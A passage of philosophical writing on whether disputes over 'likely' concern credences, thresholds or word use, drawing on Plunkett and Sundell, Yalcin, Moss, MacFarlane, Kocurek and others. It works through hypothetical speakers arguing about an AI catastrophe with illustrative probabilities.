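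In Case 2, Ana's credence is 60%, Ben's is 10%, and both use a threshold of 50%. The content of her sentence is the set of credence functions that give the catastrophe more than 50%, and the content of his is the set that give it 50% or less. Each speaker's own credence function is in the set they express, so both are sincere. No function is in both sets, so nobody could accept both sentences.

The expressivist explanation makes the dispute canonical on Plunkett and Sundell's wider definition, since sets of credence functions conflict when they have no member in common. Plunkett and Sundell also grant that people in a canonical dispute very probably mean the same by their words, as Ana and Ben do here, so a negotiation over "likely" has nothing left to explain.

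Common ground is usually thought of as a set of propositions that everyone in a conversation takes for granted. Yalcin suggests representing it by a set of probability functions instead, so that a speaker who calls something probable is proposing that the group treat it as probable. On this view, Ana proposes that she and Ben treat catastrophe as more probable than not, and Ben rejects that proposal when he says "No."

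He might change his mind if he learned more. His odds on catastrophe are 1 to 9, so to pass 50% he would need evidence more than nine times as probable if a catastrophe is coming as if one is not. To reach Ana's 60%, he would need evidence 13.5 times as probable.

A bet would also show the difference. If a ticket paid $1 in the event of the catastrophe, and collecting the money were no problem, Ana would value it at 60 cents and Ben at 10 cents. If he sold it to her for 35 cents, each would expect to gain 25 cents. In Case 1 and Case 3(a), both value the ticket at 10 cents, so no price would give both an expected gain.

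However, Case 2 does not show that expressivism is true. Ana and Ben share an evidence base, so someone who thinks "likely" describes evidence can say that they hold conflicting beliefs about what that evidence supports, and that at least one of them is wrong. The two theories differ about cases where speakers have different evidence, as might the forecasters in Lima and Oslo who have never spoken. Their statements are compatible if each describes only the evidence in their own city, but conflict if they express credences of 60% and 10%.

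Conflicting degrees of belief may not be enough for a disagreement. Suppose a croupier has seen a coin land heads and a player has not. The croupier's credence in heads is 100% and the player's is 50%, and nobody could have both at once. Yet most people would say that the croupier knows something the player doesn't, not that the two disagree. The player will adopt the croupier's credence as soon as the croupier reports the result. Ana and Ben's case is different because they have the same evidence and each has kept their own view after hearing the other's.

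#### Whether either of them is right

If neither Ana nor Ben describes a fact about probability, it is not obvious what would make one of them right. On Moss's theory, as MacFarlane presents it, a probabilistic belief can still be true or false. Suppose a criminal has good reason to think Bond is probably in London, but Bond is somewhere else. Moss holds that the criminal's belief may be justified but is false, because it is inconsistent with the truth that Bond is not in London. On this theory, Ana's statement in Case 2 was false if ten years pass without a catastrophe, and Ben's was false if one happens in that time.

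MacFarlane doubts that Moss can consistently call such a belief justified. Calling a belief justified normally means that the person formed it in a way that could be expected to lead to the truth. But if I judge probabilistic beliefs by my own information, other people, who reason from theirs, will reach what I count as true only by luck. MacFarlane prefers to say that the truth of such a belief depends on who is assessing it. On either view, whether a forecaster reasoned well is a separate question from whether her belief was true. Ana gave "no catastrophe" a probability of 40%, so a decade without one would be weak evidence that she had reasoned badly.

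Buchanan and Dogramaci (2024) argue in *Belief about Probability* that to have a credence is to have a belief about an evidential probability, that is, about how strongly evidence supports a claim. If so, Ana cannot voice her credence without voicing a belief about the evidence, and the contrast between expressing and describing largely disappears. The issue is unresolved, and *Are Credences Thoughts about Probability?* (2025) lists several arguments against views of this kind. One appeals to the limited concepts of animals and young children. For example, a dog may be fairly confident that dinner is coming without having any notion of evidential support. The outcome would affect how Case 2 is described but not the basic verdict, since Ana and Ben would still have conflicting states of mind about the catastrophe.

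### Case 1, where the credences match

In Case 1, Ana and Ben both have a credence of 10% in the catastrophe, so the expressivist has to find some other conflict between them. Whether their sentences conflict depends on who sets the threshold for "likely".

If the threshold for "likely" in English is 50% for everyone, the two sentences conflict as they do in Case 2, but Ana's credence falls outside the set that her sentence expresses, so she has voiced a confidence she does not have. Ben's "No" is the correct reply, and once Ana says "10%", she should withdraw her statement, as a speaker would who had said "probably" and meant "possibly". If the threshold were 5%, Ana's words would match her credence and Ben's would not. Because they share a credence and give opposite answers, one of them misreports it under any single threshold.

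Now suppose that each speaker's own threshold determines the content of their sentence. The content of Ana's sentence is the set of functions that give the catastrophe more than 5%, and the content of Ben's is the set that give it 50% or less. Functions that give it more than 5% and at most 50%, including those that give it 10%, belong to both sets. Ana and Ben no longer conflict, because each could accept the other's sentence, as the other means it, without changing their mind.

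So the expressivist can say either that one of them misused the word or that they talked past each other. Neither explains why they would keep arguing after comparing percentages. If Ana says that she knows what her credence is, and that people ought to call a 10% chance of disaster "likely", she is defending a way of using the word. Credal conflict cannot explain Case 1, because the speakers' credences do not differ.

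An expressivist could propose that "likely" also expresses some other attitude, such as alarm or a readiness to prepare. Ana and Ben could then clash in that attitude while sharing a credence. But this gives up the claim that the word expresses only a credence, and brings the view closer to Hare's account of "good". It also fits poorly with how people use the word, since they call pleasant and trivial things likely too. A forecaster who says that sunshine is likely is not alarmed. An expressivist could instead extend the view to word use itself, as Landrum does in *Non-Epistemic Disagreements* for disputes like the one about whether Secretariat is an athlete.

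### Case 3, where they favour different evidence

The expressivist can explain case 3(b) with little difficulty. Ana's credence is 60% and Ben's is 1%, so their sentences conflict, and each sentence matches its speaker's credence.

Ana and Ben would spend most of their time arguing over whether to trust the record or the arguments. On the expressivist account, the reasons they give are reasons for having one credence rather than another, so settling which evidence to trust settles how confident to be. The account doesn't need to treat the evidence base as part of what "likely" means.

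The metalinguistic account can also describe Case 3(b), with Ana advocating one evidence base for "likely" and Ben another, but the dispute is about credence, whatever else it may involve. If they agreed to tie "likely" to the expert arguments, Ben would accept that the catastrophe is "likely" in that sense but still think it had a 1% chance, and nearly all of their disagreement would remain. If he instead came to trust the arguments and raised his credence to 60%, he would start calling the catastrophe likely without any agreement about the word.

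In Case 3(a), Ana and Ben have the same overall credence, 10%, and the same threshold. Ana still calls the catastrophe likely, so her words express a confidence that she lacks, as they would in Case 1 with a single threshold of 50%. Ben's words match his credence, but partly by accident, since he bases them on the record alone. If both had given the experts much more weight and reached an overall credence of 55%, Ben would be the one whose words did not match.

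One way for the expressivist to interpret Ana more charitably is to supply the missing "if the expert arguments are sound". The content of her claim would then be the set of credence functions that give catastrophe a probability above 50% on that condition, and Ben may well have such a function himself.

The other draws on Moss's observation that people understand expressions such as "might be likely" most easily when they imagine a speaker who has several sources of information and is not sure which to trust. For example, detectives are trying to identify a masked murderer, and a few experts think it is probably John while most think it is probably Mary. A detective who weighs up all the advice can say that it isn't probably John, while one who is still unsure whom to trust can say that it might be that it is probably John. Ana is in a similar position if she gives the expert arguments a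 15% chance of being sound, and could say, "It might be that catastrophe is likely."

MacFarlane thinks that Moss's theory allows too many readings of this sort. He argues that, if the theory were right, someone who has rolled a fair die and not looked should be able to say, "It might be probable that the die came up 4," because learning that it did would make it certain. But the sentence suggests that the die may be loaded. This is a problem for the general theory more than for Ana's case, since her uncertainty about the arguments resembles uncertainty about whether a die is fair. The phrase still does not help to explain the dispute, because Ben can accept it too if he has the same doubts.

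Moss also notes that such phrases can convey how firm a credence is. For example, Liem's father Eric has seen him wear green on 500 of 800 days, and Liem's friend Madeleine has seen him wear green on five of eight. Both have a credence of 62.5% that he is wearing green today. If they then saw him in other colours for eight days running and followed the frequencies, Madeleine's credence would fall to about 31% (5 in 16), while Eric's would fall only to about 62% (500 in 808). Eric can therefore say that green is "definitely likely", while Madeleine should say only that it "might be probable". Ana and Ben might similarly differ in how firmly they hold their 10%. However, the plain sentence "It is likely" does not require any particular firmness, so this difference would not make one of them accept it and the other reject it.

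In Case 3(a), the metalinguistic account is left with only the dispute over which evidence "likely" should track. Ana and Ben agree on every figure, so if they keep arguing once all of this is in the open, the choice of evidence is the only thing in the case they could be arguing about. The expressivist can still object that Ana is misusing the word, because an unqualified "likely" in English expresses the speaker's overall credence. If Ana replies that people should use it differently in warnings, she is making a proposal about the word, as the metalinguistic account predicts.

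### Conflicting credences without expressivism

One can accept that Ana and Ben disagree by having different credences without accepting an expressivist theory of what their sentences mean. According to Khoo, Torfinn Huvenes defends contextualism this way, arguing that some disputes over words such as "might" are disagreements in credence. On a contextualist reading, the forecasters in Lima and Oslo each describe their own evidence and both speak truly, but they still have credences of 60% and 10%, and their words reveal this. This is compatible with Plunkett and Sundell's principle that disagreement is a conflict in what people accept, not in what they utter.

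If Huvenes is right, Case 2 is evidence that the speakers' credences conflict, but not that the meanings of their sentences are sets of credence functions. An expressivist would call the dispute canonical because the sentences themselves conflict. A contextualist who gives each speaker a separate evidence base would classify it differently, since on that view only the speakers' states of mind conflict.

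Khoo objects that the suggestion predicts too many acceptable replies. If someone says, "I think it's likely to rain," and a companion answers, "No, I think it's not likely to rain," the answer sounds wrong, although the two speakers have reported conflicting credences. It should sound fine if different credences are enough for disagreement, and disagreeing with what someone says is generally enough to justify a "No". Khoo discusses a similar case elsewhere in the same paper, in which Sue says, "I'm a doctor," and Tim replies, "No, I'm not a doctor."

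The objection shows that a difference in credence is not enough to justify a "No", but the difference may still be a disagreement. The companion could have said, "Really? I think it's not likely," and the two would still have had different expectations about the rain. The companion could also have said, "No, it isn't likely," which sounds fine. So the trouble seems to come from answering a remark with "No" and then only reporting one's own opinion. One way to repair Huvenes's suggestion is to say that a speaker who calls rain likely both reveals a credence and advises the listener to share it. "No" then rejects the advice. A bare report of one's own credence gives no advice, so there is nothing for "No" to reject.

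Expressivists can also explain the difference between "It's likely to rain" and "I think it's likely to rain", since the first expresses a credence while the second can be heard as reporting one. But people often say "I think" merely to soften a claim, which is why "No, it isn't" is still a natural reply to the second sentence.

Saying "No" to a report about word use is just as odd, as when Ana says, "I call anything above 5% likely," and Ben answers, "No, I call anything above 50% likely." His "No" would make sense if she had said that everyone should use the word her way. On either account, Ana must want something that Ben can refuse, either that he share her credence or that he follow her usage.

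## Theories that put word choice and degrees of belief in one model

When Ana calls a catastrophe likely, she could want Ben to share her credence, to use the word as she does, or both. Several philosophers have built models in which the same sentence can serve either purpose, depending on what the speakers already agree about. Most of these models start from Robert Stalnaker's theory of assertion.

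Stalnaker represents the common ground as a set of possible worlds, the ways things might be that nobody in the conversation has ruled out. An assertion is a proposal to shrink this set. If someone says that it is snowing in Vienna and nobody objects, the group drops every world in which it isn't. Two speakers disagree when accepting both of their assertions would leave no worlds.

Rudolph argues that the theory has trouble with disputes between speakers who agree on all the facts. Suppose a resident of Buffalo, New York, says the city is in the Midwest, and a visitor says it isn't, because the official Midwest region excludes New York. The resident knows this but thinks the city's industrial history and dialect make it Midwestern. Both could know everything about Buffalo, the official definition and how Americans use the word. They would then consider the same worlds possible, yet they plainly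 disagree.

Stalnaker has a device that might help. If you hear someone shout "I'm hungry" and don't recognise the voice, you still learn that whoever is shouting is hungry. Perhaps the resident is similarly telling the visitor that Buffalo belongs to whatever region "the Midwest" refers to. But Rudolph doubts that the facts always determine one correct meaning, and cannot see what the two could discover that would prove either right. Kocurek, in *Verbal Disagreement and Semantic Plans*, adds that if both speakers know how their community uses a word, they should agree on claims about that usage.

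### Pairs of a world and an interpretation

Rudolph, Kocurek and Ethan Jerzak propose that the common ground should represent language as well as the world. They treat it as a set of pairs, each containing a possible world and an interpretation, which assigns a meaning to every word. "Buffalo is in the Midwest" is true at a pair if Buffalo, as it is in that world, falls under "the Midwest" on that interpretation. When the resident and the visitor agree on the facts, the sentence removes the interpretations that leave Buffalo out, but no worlds.

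Semantic expressivism holds that anyone who asserts a sentence expresses commitments about how to use its words, along with beliefs about the world. Unlike expressivism about probability talk, it covers assertions in general, not just those with words such as "likely". Someone could accept either view without the other.

Expressing such a commitment is different from describing it. Kocurek contrasts two exchanges about Pluto, which astronomers stopped counting as a planet in 2006. In the first, one person says, "I plan to use the word 'planet' so that it applies to Pluto," and another says, "Well, I plan to use it so that it doesn't." Both could be telling the truth. In the second, one says, "Pluto is a planet," and the other says, "Pluto is not a planet." These claims conflict because no pair makes both true. The same difference explains why Ben's "No" sounds odd when Ana has only reported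 her own threshold for "likely".

Barker's earlier model, developed for vague adjectives, pairs worlds with standards. Stöger (2026) gives a numerical example in *How should we explain metalinguistic disputes?* Suppose everyone knows that Feynman is 180 cm tall, and the thresholds for "tall" still open are 178, 179, 181 and 183 cm. If the group accepts "Feynman is tall", only 178 and 179 remain. If everyone instead agrees on a threshold of 180 cm but his height could be 172, 176, 180 or 183 cm, accepting the sentence leaves heights of 180 and 183. The sentence has the same content in both cases, but what listeners learn from it, the threshold for "tall" or Feynman's height, depends on which of the two they already know.

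### Pairs of a credence and a threshold

As an illustration, the model can be applied to "likely", though Barker, Rudolph and Kocurek do not propose this. One can replace the world with a credence function c, as Yalcin does for the common ground, and the interpretation with a threshold t. "It is likely that p" is then true at a pair (c, t) when c(p) > t.

Suppose the credence is either 10% or 60%, and the threshold for "likely" is either 5% or 50%. That gives four pairs of credence and threshold. "Likely" is false only at (10%, 50%), so accepting "likely" removes that pair, and accepting "not likely" removes the other three. The effect of accepting either claim depends on which pairs were open beforehand.

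| Already common ground | Pairs open (credence, threshold) | Left after "likely" | Left after "not likely" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credence of 10% | (10%, 5%), (10%, 50%) | (10%, 5%) | (10%, 50%) |
| Threshold of 50% | (10%, 50%), (60%, 50%) | (60%, 50%) | (10%, 50%) |
| Neither | All four | (10%, 5%), (60%, 5%), (60%, 50%) | (10%, 50%) |

In Case 1 (top row), Ana and Ben share a credence of 10%, so her assertion can only fix the threshold, as the metalinguistic account predicts. In Case 2 (middle row), they share a threshold of 50%, so her assertion can only fix the credence, as expressivists predict. If they shared a credence of 60% instead, "likely" would be true at every open pair, so Ana would tell Ben nothing new.

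In the bottom row the dispute is mixed, because the three pairs that remain after Ana says "likely" differ in both credence and threshold. Suppose Ben trusts Ana and at first treated the four pairs as equally probable. Her statement raises the probability that the right credence is 60% from 1/2 to 2/3, and it does the same for the probability that the threshold is 5%. If he then finds out that her threshold is 5%, the probability of the 60% credence falls back to 1/2, and he has learned nothing about the catastrophe. If he finds out that her threshold is 50%, the probability of the 60% credence rises to 1. Stöger, following Barker, expects most conversations to be mixed, since people are usually unsure about both the facts and the words.

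Kocurek tests how far a disagreement is verbal by holding both speakers' beliefs fixed, switching one speaker to the other's interpretation, and checking whether they still disagree about the sentence. Kocurek then reverses the roles. In Case 1 the disagreement disappears whichever speaker switches, so it is wholly verbal. In Case 2 the speakers already share a threshold, so switching changes nothing and the disagreement remains. Kocurek would call this disagreement wholly factual, although an expressivist about probability talk might prefer to call it wholly about credence.

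The test gives a less obvious result if Ana has a credence of 60% and a threshold of 5%, while Ben has a credence of 10% and a threshold of 50%. If Ben adopts her threshold, he will agree that the catastrophe is likely, because 10% is more than 5%. If Ana adopts his instead, they will still disagree, because she will still call it likely. Kocurek calls this kind of disagreement partly verbal. In Kocurek's example, one person thinks that Pluto has cleared its orbit of other objects but doesn't require this of a planet, while the other thinks that it hasn't and does require it.

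So whether a shared definition would end an argument can depend on whose definition the speakers choose. If everyone at a meeting adopted a threshold of 5%, they would all agree that the catastrophe was likely, but Ana's and Ben's credences would still be 50 percentage points apart. People can also agree on the word from the start despite such a gap. If one person has a credence of 60% and a threshold of 50%, and another has a credence of 10% and a threshold of 5%, both will say "likely" and may never find out how differently they see the risk.

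In Case 3(a), an interpretation must also specify which evidence "likely" tracks. With a threshold of 50%, "likely" is true only relative to the expert arguments (60%). "Not likely" is true relative to both the record of past technologies (1%) and the total evidence (10%), so if Ben says only "No, it isn't", Ana cannot tell which of the two he has in mind.

The model is compatible with both accounts, but it does not determine which fits a given argument. An observer who assumes the speakers share a credence will read the exchange as a dispute about the word "likely", while one who assumes they share a threshold will read it as a dispute about the risk. Choosing between these readings requires independent evidence about what the speakers took for granted.

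### Plans for using words

Semantic expressivists do not need to suppose that everyone who says "likely" has a particular threshold in mind, which would be unrealistic. Kocurek says that what people mean by a word depends on their semantic plan, an intention to interpret the word in a certain way, which is different from a belief about what the word means in their language. Someone who knows the astronomers' definition of "planet" may still plan to count Pluto as one.

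A plan may be conditional, as when you intend to eat wherever your friends want to but don't know where that is until they tell you. A plan may also be partial. You might know all about the restaurants, have friends who don't mind which you choose, and still not have chosen. More information won't help then, because you just have to pick. Similarly, Ben might plan to use "likely" however the city's emergency handbook does, and need to look it up. Or he might have decided that 2% isn't likely and 90% is, but not decided about 30%.

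Kocurek represents a complete plan, called a semantic hyperplan, as a function that assigns an interpretation to each possible world. He represents an ordinary plan as a set of these functions, and the more functions the set contains, the less the speaker has decided.

MacFarlane similarly treats vagueness as a kind of indecision. On this view, "likely" has no sharp boundary for Ben because he has not fully decided where to draw one. When he calls something likely, he expresses a plan to set the threshold low enough to include it, without stating that he has such a plan. Chalmers, by contrast, considered the view that "tall" has a hidden boundary that people can be wrong about.

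Kocurek's definition of acceptance allows for indecision. A speaker accepts a sentence if it is true at every pair their beliefs and plans leave open, and rejects it if it is true at none. Suppose Ana's credence is between 8% and 12%, and she is undecided between thresholds from 2% to 6%. Every credence in her range exceeds every threshold she is considering, so she accepts that a catastrophe is likely. If Ben has the same range of credences but is undecided between thresholds from 40% to 60%, he rejects it. Someone with credences from 20% to 40% and thresholds from 30% to 50% neither accepts nor rejects it. That person could come to say "likely" either by learning something alarming or by settling on a low threshold, and might not know which had happened.

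Conditional plans can create a borderline case of verbal disagreement. Suppose Ana and Ben both plan to follow the handbook's definition of "likely", but she remembers its threshold as 5% and he remembers it as 50%. They interpret the word differently, which suggests that their disagreement is verbal, but they have the same plan and one of them has misremembered a number. Kocurek gives a definition for each verdict and thinks there is no need to choose between them. Checking the handbook would settle Ana and Ben's disagreement, but it would not settle a disagreement about what the handbook ought to say.

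Kocurek also separates deciding how to use a word from having a view about how people should use it. Plunkett and Sundell's metalinguistic negotiations are disputes about how people should use a word. Ana and Ben might use different thresholds for "likely", 5% and 50%, while thinking that either would work equally well if everybody used it, as with driving on the left or the right. They would then have a verbal dispute but not a metalinguistic negotiation, because neither thinks the other's threshold is worse. Someone might also stick to a usage out of habit while believing that another would be better. These cases are probably rare. Kocurek suggests that people normally plan to talk as they think they should, and that listeners rely on this. When Ana calls a 10% chance likely, Ben can infer that she thinks others should too.

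### How a speaker conveys a view about a word

Plunkett and Sundell do not commit to a particular explanation of how using a word can convey a view about its use. The philosopher Poppy Mankowitz proposed that the view is a conversational implicature, as when people infer "exactly one" from "one". Soria-Ruiz (2023) sets out the proposal and argues against it in *Is Metalinguistic Usage a Conversational Implicature?*

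Mankowitz relies on Paul Grice's idea that cooperative speakers try to say what they believe to be true and to be informative. When a caller says that the racehorse Secretariat is an athlete, the listener reasons in three steps:

1. If "athlete" normally excludes animals, the sentence is plainly false. If nobody has settled whether it does, the sentence makes no definite claim. A cooperative speaker would not want to say something false or uninformative.
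2. The claim that people should use "athlete" for horses like Secretariat would be neither.
3. So that is what the caller means to convey.

In Case 1, Ben knows that Ana's credence is 10%. Her sentence is obviously false if he thinks "likely" normally means "more than 50%", and he cannot tell what she is claiming if he thinks the word's meaning is unsettled. Either way, he concludes that she is proposing a use for the word.

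Soria-Ruiz objects that speakers can normally cancel an implicature. If you ask whether I'm going to a party and I say, "I have to work," you will infer that I'm not going, though I can add, "but I'll go anyway." It seems much stranger to call Secretariat an athlete and then add that nobody should use the word for that horse. Soria-Ruiz notes that this remark would be good advice in a country that executed anyone who called a horse an athlete, but its "should" would then be about prudence rather than correct usage.

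In disputes over "likely", the practical reasons for or against using the word may usually be separable from whether it applies. "It's likely, but we shouldn't use that word in the press release" is an ordinary remark. Ben's worry that people will panic and Ana's worry that they will be complacent are both practical reasons, and someone can set them aside and call the catastrophe likely. The cancellation test is therefore weaker evidence against Mankowitz's account when the argument is about warning the public than when it is about whether a horse is an athlete.

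Soria-Ruiz's argument from longer sentences carries over better. "I have to work" can suggest that I will miss the party, but "Mary thinks that I have to work" doesn't. Someone can still argue about the word "athlete" in a longer sentence, though, by saying, "If Secretariat is an athlete, then Lassie was an actor," meaning that anyone who applies the first word to a horse should apply the second to a dog. Ben could likewise say, "If an AI catastrophe is likely, then so is rolling a six." The chance of a six is about 17%, so any threshold low enough to include the catastrophe must include the six. This is a natural way to attack Ana's threshold, and it doesn't require Ben to say anything false or uninformative.

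The pair model needs no special explanation for this, because "if" operates on the full content of the sentences it joins, and that content already includes the threshold. Soria-Ruiz adds that a caller who protests that the broadcasters forgot a great athlete does not seem to be breaking any rule of conversation, so nothing would prompt listeners to reason as Mankowitz describes. The same reasoning could also lead them to claims that nobody would take the caller to be making, such as that people used to apply "athlete" to Secretariat.

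In a 2026 master's thesis comparing the implicature account with the pair model, Stöger also prefers the pair model but disagrees with Soria-Ruiz about cancellation. A speaker can say, "Secretariat is an athlete, but I don't mean that people should use the word that way, only that they do." Stöger concludes that a claim about how people should use a word can be an implicature, but a claim about how they do use it cannot. Mankowitz's account would then cover only some of the disputes it is meant to explain.

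Stöger's other objection concerns speakers who have not noticed that they are arguing about a word. On Grice's definition, a speaker must expect that the listener can work out an implicature. If Ana believes she is only making a forecast, she has no such expectation. One could loosen the definition so that an implicature is whatever the audience can reasonably infer. Suppose a professor believes that a student wants a job as a stenographer and writes a reference praising only the student's punctuality and handwriting. If the letter goes to a philosophy department, its members will reasonably infer that the professor thinks the student is a poor philosopher, although the professor meant no such thing. Stöger allows that the looser definition might cover Ana too, but it does not solve the cancellation problem.

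In the pair model, the effect of Ana's sentence depends only on its content and the common ground, not on what speakers notice. The model does require that some thresholds were still open. Stöger uses Stalnaker's notion of acceptance to argue that this is possible even if Ana and Ben both know that English speakers normally use "likely" for more than 50%. People can know something without taking it for granted in a particular conversation, so Ana may know the usual threshold and refuse to proceed on it. This argument is reasonable, but it makes the model harder to test, since the only evidence that the threshold was open may be that the two kept arguing.

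Stöger points out that the pair model also changes Plunkett and Sundell's theory, which held that the two sides of a metalinguistic dispute can say compatible things. On the pair model, the contents of "likely" and "not likely" share no pair, so the sentences conflict even in Case 1. Soria-Ruiz thinks the original idea survives, because Ana's and Ben's claims about the probability are still compatible if one holds each speaker's interpretation fixed. Whether their dispute is canonical therefore depends on whether one counts the sets of pairs or these claims as the literal content.

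### Negotiating the information itself

The pair model does not fit easily with contextualism. Kocurek argues that if context already determines the standard for a word, speakers have no question about which standard to use. When someone says "I am hungry", nobody argues about who "I" should refer to. A contextualist about "likely" therefore needs to explain how the context can still be open to negotiation. Some contextualists say that speakers negotiate the information the word depends on.

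Silk's explanation is that people accommodate one another by letting a speaker's assumptions stand when they don't object to them. If the woman in Silk's voting example had let the man's boast pass, she would have gone along with leaving women out and made it easier for him to do so again. She resisted by answering that not everyone can vote, without mentioning the meaning of any word.

Silk concludes that a person can sensibly reply "No" even when the two speakers have different things in mind, so contradictions over "might" are not enough to refute contextualism. In Case 3(a), Ben's silence would similarly let the group carry on as if only the expert arguments counted. He can object by saying, "No, it isn't. People have said that about every new technology."

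Mandelkern's *How To Do Things With Modals* (2018) gives a more exact account of "might". Suppose you see John's light on and say that he might be in his office. As with Bert's remark about the test, you don't seem to be describing your own information or everyone's pooled together. Mandelkern proposes that you are talking about the common ground as it will stand once the group has accepted or rejected your claim. You are claiming that this future common ground will be compatible with John's being in his office.

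If the group accepts a "might" claim, the claim becomes true. People who jointly take for granted that they have left a possibility open have in fact left it open, provided that at least one of them has consistent views. Mandelkern can therefore treat "might" sentences as ordinary statements of information that also work as proposals. Stalnaker's later theory instead gives them a special rule of assertion. Mandelkern objects that such a rule is hard to apply to a sentence that is only partly about what might be so, such as "He's in England or he might be in his office."

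A speaker can make a proposal by predicting that others will accept it. Similarly, a parent who tells a child, "This afternoon, you will be cleaning the rabbit cage," is giving an order by describing the future, and can do so without being sure that the child will obey. Mandelkern thinks what matters for such statements is whether the speaker is entitled to do what they are trying to do, not whether they already know the statement is true.

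Mandelkern discusses "might" and "must", so extending the account to "likely" is again an illustration. "A catastrophe is likely" would mean that the group will end up giving it a probability above the threshold. In Case 2 Ana would be proposing that she and Ben settle on a figure above 50%, much as on Yalcin's view. But an expressivist holds that she is voicing her credence without describing anything. On this account she makes a claim about the group, which is false if Ben refuses. She would still not have been wrong to make it, just as a parent is not wrong to give an order that the child ignores.

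The account does not explain Case 1. Ana and Ben have already settled on 10%, so her claim cannot become true if the threshold is 50%, and it is true before she speaks if the threshold is 5%. To explain the case, the contextualist still has to say that they are negotiating the threshold.

Case 3(a) is more promising, because Mandelkern allows a version of the theory that concerns the group's future evidence instead of its beliefs. Ana would then be proposing that the emergency committee reason from the expert arguments, at least for this discussion. On the metalinguistic account, she proposes only that they base their use of the word "likely" on those arguments. Ben could agree to her wording, if the report explained it, and still refuse to ignore the record of past technologies when planning the city's budget.

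## Tests on conversations and the objection that speakers do not think they are arguing about words

Whether Ana and Ben are arguing about a word or about a risk depends on what they took for granted when they began, which people rarely state. Plunkett and Sundell concede that there is "no simple answer" to how to tell a metalinguistic negotiation from a canonical dispute, partly because the answer depends on one's theory of what sentences mean. Still, some evidence comes from whether speakers keep arguing once they understand each other, whether they can argue without the disputed word, what reasons they give, and which ways of saying "no" sound natural.

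### Explaining what each speaker means

Thomasson (2016), in *Metaphysical Disputes and Metalinguistic Negotiation*, lists three features that make these negotiations hard to resolve. The speakers may agree on all the other facts and expect no discovery to help. They typically keep arguing even if they agree about how people actually use the word. They may also continue after realising that they use the word differently, which would end a merely verbal dispute.

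Suppose in Case 1 Ana tells Ben, "By 'likely' I mean more than 5%." On the metalinguistic account, they will keep arguing if both care which threshold the emergency committee uses. On the expressivist account, Ben should answer either "Then you should have said 'possible'" or "Then we agree", and they have nothing more to argue about because they share a credence of 10%. The same goes for Case 3(a) once Ana and Ben have told each other which evidence they tie "likely" to. If they keep arguing in either case, that is evidence of a negotiation.

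In Case 2, Ana and Ben have nothing to clarify because they already use "likely" in the same way, and they keep arguing because their credences are 60% and 10%. Continued argument therefore suggests a negotiation only if the speakers turn out to have meant different things, and even then it can mislead. In Case 3(b), they would discover that they tie "likely" to different evidence, but they would keep arguing mainly because one has a credence of 60% and the other 1%. The test is good at ruling out merely verbal disputes but does not reliably distinguish the remaining kinds.

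People also persist for reasons unrelated to either account. Ben may not believe that Ana's credence is as low as 10%, or may not want to say "Then we agree" in front of an audience. Giving up is easier to interpret. If Ana gives up when she learns that most people don't call a 10% chance likely, she was trying to describe common usage, like the guests at Barker's party, and not to change it.

### Arguing without the word

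Chalmers proposes a more direct test in *Verbal Disputes*. The speakers stop using the disputed term and look for a sentence in the remaining vocabulary that they still disagree about and that was part of their original dispute. If they can't find one, the dispute was wholly verbal. The bystanders in the squirrel example would not find one, since they agree about how the man and the squirrel moved.

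For "likely", the obvious replacement is a percentage.

| Case | Overall credences | What Ana and Ben can still argue about |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% and 10% | What to do about a 10% chance of catastrophe |
| 2 | 60% and 10% | How probable the catastrophe is |
| 3(a) | 10% and 10% | Which evidence a warning should report |
| 3(b) | 60% and 1% | How probable the catastrophe is, and which evidence to trust |

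Asking the speakers to switch to numbers separates Case 1 from Case 2 more cleanly than any other test. If the expressivist explanation of a dispute is right, the credences they state should differ. If they were negotiating over the word, their credences may match, but the practical question that made the word matter should come up. Ana can say, "The city should have a plan for a 10% chance of catastrophe," and Ben can deny it, without either using the word "likely". If they agree about that too, they had little reason to argue about the word.

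The questioner should ask each speaker for an overall credence, or for the price at which they would buy a bet, rather than for "the probability". If asked for "the probability", Ana in Case 3(a) may well answer 60%, because she has been talking about the expert arguments, and Ben may answer 1%. Their dispute would then wrongly look like Case 3(b).

A gap between the speakers' credences may also be irrelevant to their original dispute. Suppose Ana's credence is 15% and her threshold for "likely" is 5%, while Ben's credence is 8% and his threshold is 50%. If Ana lowered her credence to 8%, she would still call the catastrophe likely, and if Ben raised his to 15%, he would still deny that it is. Their different thresholds would explain their whole dispute about whether the catastrophe is likely. Chalmers's condition that the leftover disagreement must have been part of the original one is therefore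 essential.

The ban must also cover near-synonyms, since Ana and Ben could have the same argument about "a real possibility" or "a serious risk". And someone who has never thought in percentages may make up a number to satisfy the questioner.

Even so, the test suits "likely" better than it suits "good". Plunkett and Sundell discuss a difficulty with the most basic evaluative words, which people use to explain all the others. Two people who disagree about how to use "should" can't state the question without relying on that word. Plunkett and Sundell allow that disputes over such words may have to be canonical, though philosophers do not agree on which words are basic. Ana and Ben can state their thresholds for "likely" in numbers, so they would face this difficulty only if they disagreed about what a probability is.

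### The reasons speakers give

Someone who says it is probably raining and is asked why will mention dark clouds or wet umbrellas. As Yalcin observes, these reasons concern the rain, not anyone's evidence about it. People who call a catastrophe likely do the same. They discuss whether anyone could control a system more capable than its makers, or what happened with earlier technologies, and they seldom mention the word "likely". This fits the podcast study by Koçak and colleagues, in which few of the underlying conflicts concerned definitions.

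The expressivist explains this easily, because a reason to be more confident that the catastrophe will happen is also a reason to call it likely. If Ana were advocating a way of using the word, we would expect her to defend that use, for example by saying that people ignore milder warnings. This is the strongest conversational evidence for the expressivist explanation of ordinary disputes about risk.

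The reasons speakers give count less heavily against contextualism. Someone who says "The evidence points to rain" is plainly describing evidence, but would also mention the clouds if asked why. Evidence for rain consists mostly of facts about the weather, so someone describing what the evidence supports and someone expressing a credence will give much the same reasons.

People can also negotiate over a word without mentioning it. In Rudolph's example, the resident who insists that Buffalo is in the Midwest appeals to facts about the city. Chao's *Metalinguistic Negotiation and its Limits* discusses a nineteenth-century court case, which the philosopher Mark Sainsbury had examined, about whether an oil merchant owed a tax on whale oil as fish oil. The merchant and the inspector both knew that whales are air-breathing mammals, but the inspector used "fish" for all sea creatures and the merchant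 refused to use it for mammals. The jury heard from anatomists, merchants and seafarers about whether whales are fish. Classified by whether the speakers talked about words or about the world, this dispute would seem to be about whales.

A better question is whether accepting the reason would change the other speaker's credence. In Case 1, suppose Ana reports a new finding that is twice as probable if a catastrophe is coming as if one is not. Ben's odds would go from 1:9 to 2:9, and his credence from 10% to about 18%. If she says instead, "Nobody would be left to repair the damage," his credence should stay at 10%, because the severity of a disaster does not make it more probable. But Ana can give severity as a reason for a lower threshold, so her remark about the hazard supports a way of using the word. Anyone who counted every remark about the hazard as a sign of conflicting credences would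 therefore overestimate how often credences conflict.

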